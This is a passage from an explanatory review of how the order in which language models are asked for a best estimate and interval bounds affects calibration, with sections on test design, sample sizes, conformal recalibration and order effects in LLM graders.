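The prompt may have contributed to the flat coverage. The published version gives the chance of the truth falling below the lower bound as 100 − c/2 per cent, where c is the requested level. For a 90% interval, this is 55% instead of the correct 5%. The prompt then gives the overall level correctly, so if the models received the formula as printed, their instructions were contradictory.

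The models adjusted their intervals to the difficulty of the questions. Relative to the size of the bounds, intervals were widest on finance, where coverage was lowest, and narrowest on general knowledge. Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the models had some awareness of what they didn't know but couldn't change their confidence on request.

#### Showing the model other intervals

In another experiment, Bahaj and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, such as "I read in a book that the right answer is", followed by an interval. They intended the hints to mislead, but GPT-4o-mini's coverage on finance rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%. They acknowledge that they generated the hints around the correct answer, so a model could improve its coverage by copying them. A researcher who inserts a best estimate into a conversation to test its effect on the bounds should therefore choose that estimate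 without reference to the correct answer.

Bahaj and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals for a question, presented as answers from a group of people. The model picked the likeliest and then proposed a new interval. Coverage for the picked intervals was about the same as before, but for the new ones it was clearly lower:

| Questions | Original intervals | Picked | Newly proposed |
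|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 18.3% | 18.1% | 14.9% |
| Medicine | 60.3% | 60.6% | 51.0% |
| General knowledge | 68.0% | 67.5% | 58.9% |

In this experiment, a model wrote worse bounds after reading numbers it had generated earlier. This is compatible with anchoring, but the model may have narrowed the intervals, moved them away from the truth, or both. The setup also differs from writing a best estimate and then the bounds, because the model read whole intervals that it had no reason to recognise as its own.

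### Fixed ranges and round numbers

Another approach is to fix the width of the interval and ask for a probability. Michael and colleagues did this with LifeEval, which asks models to guess ages at death. Models were much too confident that their guesses were within one year of the truth, but underconfident that they were within 20 years. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, but they had a 92.0% chance of being right.

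These answers don't fit a single normal distribution. The confidence for the one-year margin implies a standard deviation of about 2 years, while the confidence for the 20-year margin implies about 15 years. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over models and people of different ages, but it suggests that a model can be overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones in the same task. A question order that widened every interval might improve calibration at one confidence level and worsen it at another, so a direct test should include at least two levels, such as 50% and 90%.

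Models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In LifeEval, 91% of chat models' confidence figures and 61% of reasoning models' were multiples of five. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found similar clustering in six models' stated confidence in their answers to knowledge and maths questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common figures made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

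The preference persisted on unusual scales. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's replies were still multiples of five, although only a fifth of the whole numbers on that scale are. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were clearly outside the permitted range. With a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, all six models' confidence was more informative about whether their answers were right. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information.

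This makes it more plausible that language models give wider intervals after a best estimate for the reason Bruza and colleagues propose, which is that the estimate uses up a round number. However, Dai and Wang studied confidence figures, and a model may round a population or a price much less. A direct test could record how coarsely the model rounds each number. If the explanation is right, intervals should widen most after a best estimate on questions where the model rounds most.

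### What a direct test should compare

For a question such as the population of Montreal, a direct test would ask for three numbers: a lower bound that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, an upper bound that it has a 5% chance of exceeding, and a median as the best estimate. One prompt would put the median first and another would put it last, with the rest of the wording identical. A range-only prompt would define the two bounds in the same way but leave out the median. These are the main comparisons:

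| Comparison | What a difference in the bounds would mean |
|---|---|
| Best estimate first and bounds first, each in one reply | Order matters when both prompts request the same numbers |
| Bounds first in one reply and range only | Announcing that a best estimate will follow changes the bounds |
| Best estimate in an earlier turn and range only | A best estimate already in the conversation changes the bounds |

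The last comparison requires two requests in the same conversation. The researcher asks for the model's best estimate first, then for the bounds. Reversing this order takes little extra work because the first request is then the same as the range-only question. The researcher can reuse the replies to that question and ask for the best estimate in a second turn.

The researcher should also collect best estimates in separate calls with no shared conversation. These estimates are a baseline for testing whether writing the bounds first improves the best estimate, because the bounds can't affect them. Jhang's results suggest that sharing a reply can make related answers more consistent. Four model configurations estimated the probability that someone had a certain trait and the probability that the person had both that trait and another. Logically, the second probability can't exceed the first.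 The second probability minus the first was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher in separate calls than in one reply.

#### Reasoning

Researchers should run each comparison with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the reply should begin with the first requested number, because otherwise the model could write a best estimate in an introductory sentence. With reasoning on, researchers should check any visible reasoning trace for a best estimate that appears before any bounds. If order affects the bounds only when reasoning is off, it will matter little to people who leave reasoning on.

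#### Choosing questions

The procedure of Renda and colleagues is a good source of questions because it produces checkable statistics that a model is unlikely to have memorised. Using public tables is risky. Michael and colleagues found strong evidence in 22% of LifeEval replies that the model had used specific values from the life tables that determined the correct answers. A model that knows the answer will give a very narrow interval in either order, so such questions would dilute an order effect.

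#### Incoherent and missing answers

A researcher should keep every reply, including those in which the best estimate lies outside the bounds. Those intervals can still be scored, and if one question order produces more of these contradictions, that is also a finding. Discarding the replies, as Mandel and colleagues did with people's incoherent answers, could hide it. If the lower bound exceeds the upper, the researcher can count the interval as a miss in the main analysis and swap the bounds in a second one.

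Researchers can also check a model's answers to related questions against each other. *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes asking models in separate sessions for the number of species in a genus of birds, in its family and in its order. A genus can't contain more species than its family, so some contradictions are obvious even without the true values.

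Unusable replies also need careful handling. Across their question sets, Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". If one question order produced more of these replies, leaving them out would remove some of that order's most uncertain answers.

One missing answer can change a conclusion. Jhang found that an answer format shifted one model's estimates by 1.64 points, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.24, when the question with the missing answer was left out. When Jhang included all 90 questions and assigned the missing answer the worst possible value, the shift was 1.14 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 3.18, which includes zero. In a test of question order, the equivalent check is to count missing replies as misses in the order with higher coverage and as hits in the other.

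### Telling better calibration from wider intervals

Higher coverage could come from wider intervals alone. Bahaj and colleagues, for instance, combined three of GPT-4o-mini's intervals into one that ran from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. Coverage on general knowledge rose from 68% for single intervals to 76%, but the combined interval is always at least as wide as the widest of the three.

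To separate the two effects, a researcher can stretch the narrower set of intervals until both sets have the same average width, and then compare coverage and interval scores. Suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The true values are normally distributed around the middle of the model's intervals, with a standard deviation of 5 on easy questions and 15 on hard ones. The table shows one set of 90% intervals given with the best estimate first, and two possible results of asking for the bounds first:

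| Intervals | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average width | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate first | ±10 | ±10 | 20 | 72.5% | 66 |
| Best estimate first, stretched by half | ±15 | ±15 | 30 | 84.0% | 55 |
| Bounds first, uniformly wider | ±15 | ±15 | 30 | 84.0% | 55 |
| Bounds first, wider only on hard questions | ±7.5 | ±22.5 | 30 | 86.6% | 42 |

If asking for the bounds first widens every interval by the same proportion, coverage rises by 11.5 points and the interval score improves from 66 to 55. That improvement is real, because the original intervals were too narrow, but a user could get exactly the same result by multiplying the widths by 1.5 and keeping the original question order.

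If the bounds-first intervals are wider only on the hard questions, their interval score is better than that of the stretched intervals (42 versus 55) because their widths match the difficulty of the questions. Coverage differs by only 2.6 points, so comparing coverage alone would miss most of this improvement.

The researcher should stretch each interval around its midpoint. If intervals were stretched around the best estimate, a change in that estimate could affect the rescaled interval's coverage, as in the human experiments with a chosen confidence level. For positive quantities of very different sizes, the researcher should calculate widths and midpoints on a log scale. The researcher should use the same multiplier for every question and calculate it from the widths, without using the true values. The researcher could also shrink the wider set to match the narrower one, to check whether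 the conclusion depends on which set is rescaled.

### How many questions a test needs

Because the same questions appear in both orders, only those on which the two intervals give different results provide evidence of a difference in coverage. Let a be the share of questions that one order covers and the other misses, and b the share for which the reverse is true. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a paired test (McNemar's test) needs approximately this many questions:

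n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

If changing the order makes 10% of questions newly covered and 5% newly missed, n is about 470. Roughly 47 questions would then change in one direction and 23 or 24 in the other. The number needed depends heavily on these shares:

| Newly covered | Newly missed | Gain in coverage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
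| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1,100 |
| 7% | 5% | 2 points | 2,350 |

A gain of ten points, like the one Block and Harper found when people wrote down an estimate, would be easy to detect. Detecting a two-point effect would take more questions than most of the benchmarks described earlier contain, although Bahaj and colleagues' collection of nearly 7,000 would be large enough. The required number rises if more questions change in both directions, even when the net gain is the same.

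Using different questions for each order would be very inefficient, because detecting a rise in coverage from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 questions per order, or 2,500 in total. Testing five models, with a stricter significance level of 1% for each, would also raise the requirement from 470 questions to about 700.

Sampling several replies to each question can reduce the number of questions needed, because some of the changes between orders come from random variation in the replies. If this variation accounts for half of the variance in the difference between orders, averaging ten replies per question in each order reduces the number of questions needed from 470 to about 260. Extra replies hardly help if random variation accounts for very little of the variance.

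Ten replies to one question can't be treated as ten independent questions, though. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), an engineering post by the job-search company Indeed, recommends a cluster bootstrap for repeated samples. The researcher repeatedly draws questions at random, with replacement, keeps all the replies to each question together, and recalculates the result each time. For the equal-width comparison, the researcher also recalculates the multiplier each time. If several questions come from the same paper or dataset, the researcher should draw whole papers or datasets instead.

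A test with 470 questions, three formats, ten replies per question, and reasoning on and off would need 28,200 replies per model, not counting the two-turn versions. Jhang's study used about 32,000 calls, so a single researcher could run such a test on at least one model.

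## What order means for models used as forecasters and graders

People who use language models to forecast or to grade written work have to choose a question order without a direct test to guide them. For forecasts, recalibrating the model's intervals can remove much of any difference the order makes. For grading, the order in which a model gives several scores or reads several answers has its own measurable effects.

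### Prompt wording and forecast accuracy

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each prompt, the models answered 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction.

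One prompt comes close to the bounds-first order. Its instructions were to answer the question, give a prediction interval, and then use the interval to arrive at a single probability. The average Brier score was 0.006 lower (better) than with the control prompt, with a margin of error of about 0.011. The models' overall averages were between 0.21 and 0.23, so any effect on accuracy was small. The comparison can't isolate the effect of order, because no prompt reversed the interval and the probability, and the control didn't include an interval. The instruction to answer the question may also have led some models to state a best estimate before the interval.

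Yes-or-no questions also make it impossible to check the intervals. If a model says the probability that X goes bankrupt is between 20% and 40%, neither outcome shows whether the right probability was in that range. A single probability already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, whereas a forecast of a price or a population needs a range as well. Wording might therefore change numerical intervals considerably, as it did when Qin and Andriushchenko left the confidence level out of their prompt, and still have little effect on yes-or-no forecasts.

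Several of the other prompts made the model write down numbers or candidate answers before its final forecast:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Give an interval, then a single probability | −0.006 |
| Give three answers by different reasoning and find the most consistent | +0.009 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it after each piece of information | +0.030 |
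| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select the best | +0.033 |

Only the last two instructions differed significantly from the control in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. The first and fourth instructions both have the model start from a number and adjust it, but their estimated effects go in opposite directions. Starting from a number therefore doesn't seem to help or harm forecasts by itself, and the steps that follow may matter more.

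In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt was significantly better than the control in the main analysis. One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, was worse by 0.023. It had the model state its odds, revise them under two or three imagined conditions, and then give final odds.

### Assigning the spread by rule

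A forecaster who distrusts a model's stated ranges can use a method that never asks the model for the final interval. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one. For a numerical question, the method starts with a normal distribution, calculated from past data where possible. The model then reads each piece of evidence in a separate call, reports the value it implies, and adds labels, such as whether the evidence measures the target directly and how reliable it is. A fixed table converts the labels into a standard deviation, and Bayes' rule combines everything into a final distribution.

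The table gives a standard deviation of 3% of the value for the most favourable labels. For weak, unreliable evidence only indirectly related to the target, it can be 25% or more. The standard deviation increases further if the model's repeated readings of the same evidence disagree.

In one worked case, the question was how high Apple's share price would go on 23 January 2026. The previous seven daily highs gave a starting distribution with a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. Only two pieces of evidence had much influence. They were the previous day's high and a recent opening price, with standard deviations of $12.54 and $12.40. Combining the three gives

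standard deviation = 1 / √(1/7.52² + 1/12.54² + 1/12.40²) ≈ 5.7

The final mean was $250.16, so the 80% interval runs from about $243 to $257. The model had also treated an analyst's target of $190 as evidence about the next day's price, but the method discarded the target because it was more than four standard deviations from the starting mean.

The true figure was $249.41. When the same model read all the evidence at once and forecast in the usual way, it gave $249.00 with an 80% interval from $245.50 to $253.50. Both intervals contain the true figure, but the usual forecast had the closer best estimate. Its interval was also just over half as wide, so it would get the better interval score (8.0 against 14.6). LEAP seems to have counted the previous day's high twice, once in the seven-day history and once as evidence. Without the second count, its interval would have been about 12% wider.

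LEAP reduced the average error for all five models on the benchmark's 52 numerical tasks (out of 347), but by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues compared each forecast distribution with the result, using an error score scaled to the size of the true value and capped at 1. The average fell from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With a cap of 1, an average of 0.541 means that many of GPT-5.4-mini's forecasts without LEAP were badly wrong. Much of its improvement may therefore come from avoiding gross errors rather than from a better spread. The results don't include coverage, so they don't show whether LEAP's intervals are calibrated.

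Since the model never writes the bounds, a stated best estimate can't anchor them. The separate calls also stop a number in one piece of evidence from influencing how the model reads the next. But the model still chooses the labels that determine the spread. The table is also the same for every subject, so the intervals could be too wide for share prices and too narrow for election results.

### Conformal recalibration

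Conformal recalibration keeps the intervals that a model states and adjusts them by an amount learned from its past errors. The version that Epstein and colleagues used needs only the bounds. Suppose a model has given 80% intervals for nine percentages whose true values are now known:

| Interval | True value | Distance outside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 25 | −5 |
| 40 to 50 | 48 | −2 |
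| 10 to 16 | 15 | −1 |
| 60 to 70 | 71 | 1 |
| 30 to 38 | 28 | 2 |
| 5 to 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 50 to 58 | 62 | 4 |
| 70 to 80 | 64 | 6 |
| 25 to 35 | 46 | 11 |

The last column shows how far the true value lies outside the interval. If the true value is inside, the figure is negative and gives the distance to the nearer bound. Only three of the nine intervals contain the true value.

The next step is to sort these distances from smallest to largest, as in the table, and take the one at position

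k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

where n is the number of resolved questions. Here k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth distance is 6. The forecaster then lowers every future lower bound by 6 and raises every future upper bound by 6, so a new interval of 40 to 52 becomes 34 to 58. If the eighth distance had been negative, the same rule would have narrowed the intervals.

This works because, if the next question resembles the first nine, its distance is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the original nine, in which case the widened interval contains the truth. This holds regardless of how the model produced its intervals or how its errors are distributed. However, position k exists only if there are enough resolved questions, which means at least 19 for 95% intervals and 99 for 99% intervals.

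#### Results on language models

In FermiEval, recalibration brought the coverage of all three main models close to the nominal level. The paper's headline figure, a 54% reduction in the interval score, matches GPT-4o-mini's result at the 99% level. The average reduction across the three models was 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The reduction was largest at 99% because the models' stated intervals contained the truth about as often at every level, while the penalty for a miss is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%.

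Hobor and colleagues used a version that builds the new interval around the best estimate. For each resolved question, they divided the error of the best estimate by the width of the stated interval. They then took the figure at position k, called q, and set each new interval to

best estimate ± q × stated width

Suppose a model gives a best estimate of 40% and an interval from 35% to 45%. If q is 2, the new interval runs from 20% to 60%.

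Coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5, and conclude that the intervals had to become two to five times as wide. Their formula implies twice that, because it extends the interval by q times its full original width on each side of the midpoint. The example interval grew from 10 points to 40. With q at 5, it would run from −10% to 90%, which has a good chance of containing the true value but is of little use for making decisions.

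The amount of widening was also uncertain because each combination had at most about 30 questions for calculating q. With 30 questions and a 95% level, k is 30, so the worst miss determined the width of every new interval. The recommended minimum is 15 questions per combination, which is too few to guarantee 95% coverage.

#### Recalibration and question order

Recalibration can remove some order effects. Suppose that asking for the bounds first makes every interval one and a half times as wide but leaves the best estimates unchanged. In the version of recalibration that uses the best estimate, every error divided by width is then a third smaller, and so is q. The recalibrated intervals are therefore the same in both orders.

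Order could still matter by making intervals wider on the questions where the model's errors are larger, which a single value of q can't do. It could also change the best estimate. In the experiments by Mandel and colleagues, people's best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last, and recalibration wouldn't remove a similar effect in a model. A change in the best estimate alone would move every interval centred on it, but wouldn't change intervals under the version that uses only the bounds.

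The guarantee depends on future questions resembling past ones. Formally, the old and new questions must be exchangeable, meaning that no ordering of them is more likely than any other. A correction learned from health statistics may fail on share prices. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, so intervals can still be too narrow on one subject and too wide on another.

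Changing the prompt can break the assumption even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and its 90% intervals are ±8 when it gives the best estimate first. Multiplying their width by 2.06 gives the ±16.4 needed for 90% coverage. If giving the bounds first produces intervals of ±6, the same multiplier gives only ±12.3, and coverage falls to 78%. Conversely, a multiplier fitted to the bounds-first intervals would make the estimate-first intervals too wide, with 97% coverage. Each order therefore needs its own correction.

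The same applies to other changes in how the model works. In a small experiment, Hobor and colleagues gave four models access to web search. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. A correction learned without search would probably have left both models' intervals too narrow, unless the intervals had widened as much as the errors.

### How earlier scores affect later ones

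Researchers have worried about order effects since they began using language models as graders. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a grading model's preference between two answers could depend on which came first. With ChatGPT as the grader, changing the order could make the small model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

A grader that gives several scores in one reply resembles a forecaster who gives a best estimate and two bounds. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

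This doesn't prove that the first score influenced the second. GPT-4 might have rated every quality by the same general impression, in which case the scores would have agreed just as closely in separate calls. A second experiment is better evidence because it changed only the position of the coherence score. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence score and the experts' scores was 0.400 when the model gave that score first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The loss is small, but Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for only one score per call.

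A score from an earlier round of grading can have a much larger effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". That score was a random number below 4. The table shows the change compared with a prompt that gave none of this information:

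| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Only the score change for Llama-3.1-8B could easily be due to chance in the choice of texts. The graders didn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a real low score would have been some evidence of a flaw. The attempt number could also have contributed to the effect.

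GPT-4.1's results on one creative writing task don't fit simple adjustment from the earlier score. Its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36. The first digit changed from a 93% chance of being 5 to an almost certain 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. With simple adjustment, 1.0 should have lowered the score more than 3.9 did. On a summarization task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

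Telling the model to ignore the earlier score doesn't reliably fix the problem. On the summarization task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard the earlier score, and 0.63 when the model had to analyse the text step by step. The warning worked better when Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 business messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt avoids the problem.

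### Wording, position and chance in judges' decisions

When a judge changes its verdict after a prompt is reworded, the cause may be variation between identical calls rather than the new wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using more than a million verdicts from six judges. The study combined many wordings with both orders of the two answers and repeated each combination several times.

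When each prompt is run only a few times, chance variation can look like an effect of wording. One check compared identical prompts as if they were worded differently. With two calls per prompt, the usual calculation attributed about 4 percentage points of the disagreement between one Qwen model's verdicts to wording. After correcting for chance, the estimate was close to zero. A test of question order that used one or two replies per question could produce the same error if it counted any change in an interval as an effect of order.

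Position was the largest source of disagreement for two of the judges, Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Random variation between identical calls accounted for 76% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88% for GPT-OSS.

Lowering the temperature reduces this random variation but can increase the effect of wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from one to zero, the chance that two identical calls to Qwen3.6-27B would disagree fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 points. At a temperature of zero, a small shift in the model's probabilities can change its most likely answer, and the model then gives the new answer every time. A forecaster who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable intervals may therefore make them more sensitive to question order.

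Showing a judge the answers in both orders doesn't fully correct for position bias. If the judge always picks the first answer, two votes in each order produce a 2–2 tie. Lowering the temperature produced more such ties for Qwen3.6-27B. The estimated effect of temperature on accuracy changed by 9.8 points depending on whether ties counted as no decision or were settled by a coin toss.

#### Ranges of scores

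None of these grading experiments asked for a range of scores, and it is unclear whether any others have. A researcher could ask a grader for its lowest and highest plausible scores before or after its main score, then check how often the range contained the average score from a panel of experts.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models giving single scores avoided the ends of the scale. In experiments by Stureborg and colleagues, scores out of 100 fell mostly between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. If a grader's ranges stayed within the same part of the scale, they would often miss the experts' scores for very poor work, whichever number the grader gave first.

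Repeating the same request is another way to get a range, but it measures how consistent the grader is rather than how accurate.

### Choosing an order in practice

There is no good evidence that one order is better for every model, so the most useful step is to choose an order and keep it fixed. Anyone who publishes a model's intervals should include the exact prompt, with the order of the numbers and the nominal level, and say whether the model could reason before answering. The order is unclear in several of the benchmarks described earlier, which makes their coverage figures harder to interpret.

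Forecasters with a few hundred resolved questions can test both orders on their own model by dividing the questions into three groups. They can use the first group to fit a separate correction for each order, and the second to see which order has the better interval score after correction. Comparing the orders before correction could favour one that only makes every interval wider. The third group gives a fair estimate of the winning order's coverage, since that order may have won on the second group partly by luck.

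Forecasters with only a few dozen resolved questions are unlikely to detect an order effect of realistic size. They would do better to pick either order and use all the questions for recalibration. They should recalibrate whenever they change the model, the prompt, search access or the kind of question they ask.

For grading, the evidence favours asking for one score per call and keeping earlier scores out of the prompt. This uses more tokens, since the model has to read the same text again for each score. When a model compares two answers, users should show them in both orders and decide in advance how to treat ties.
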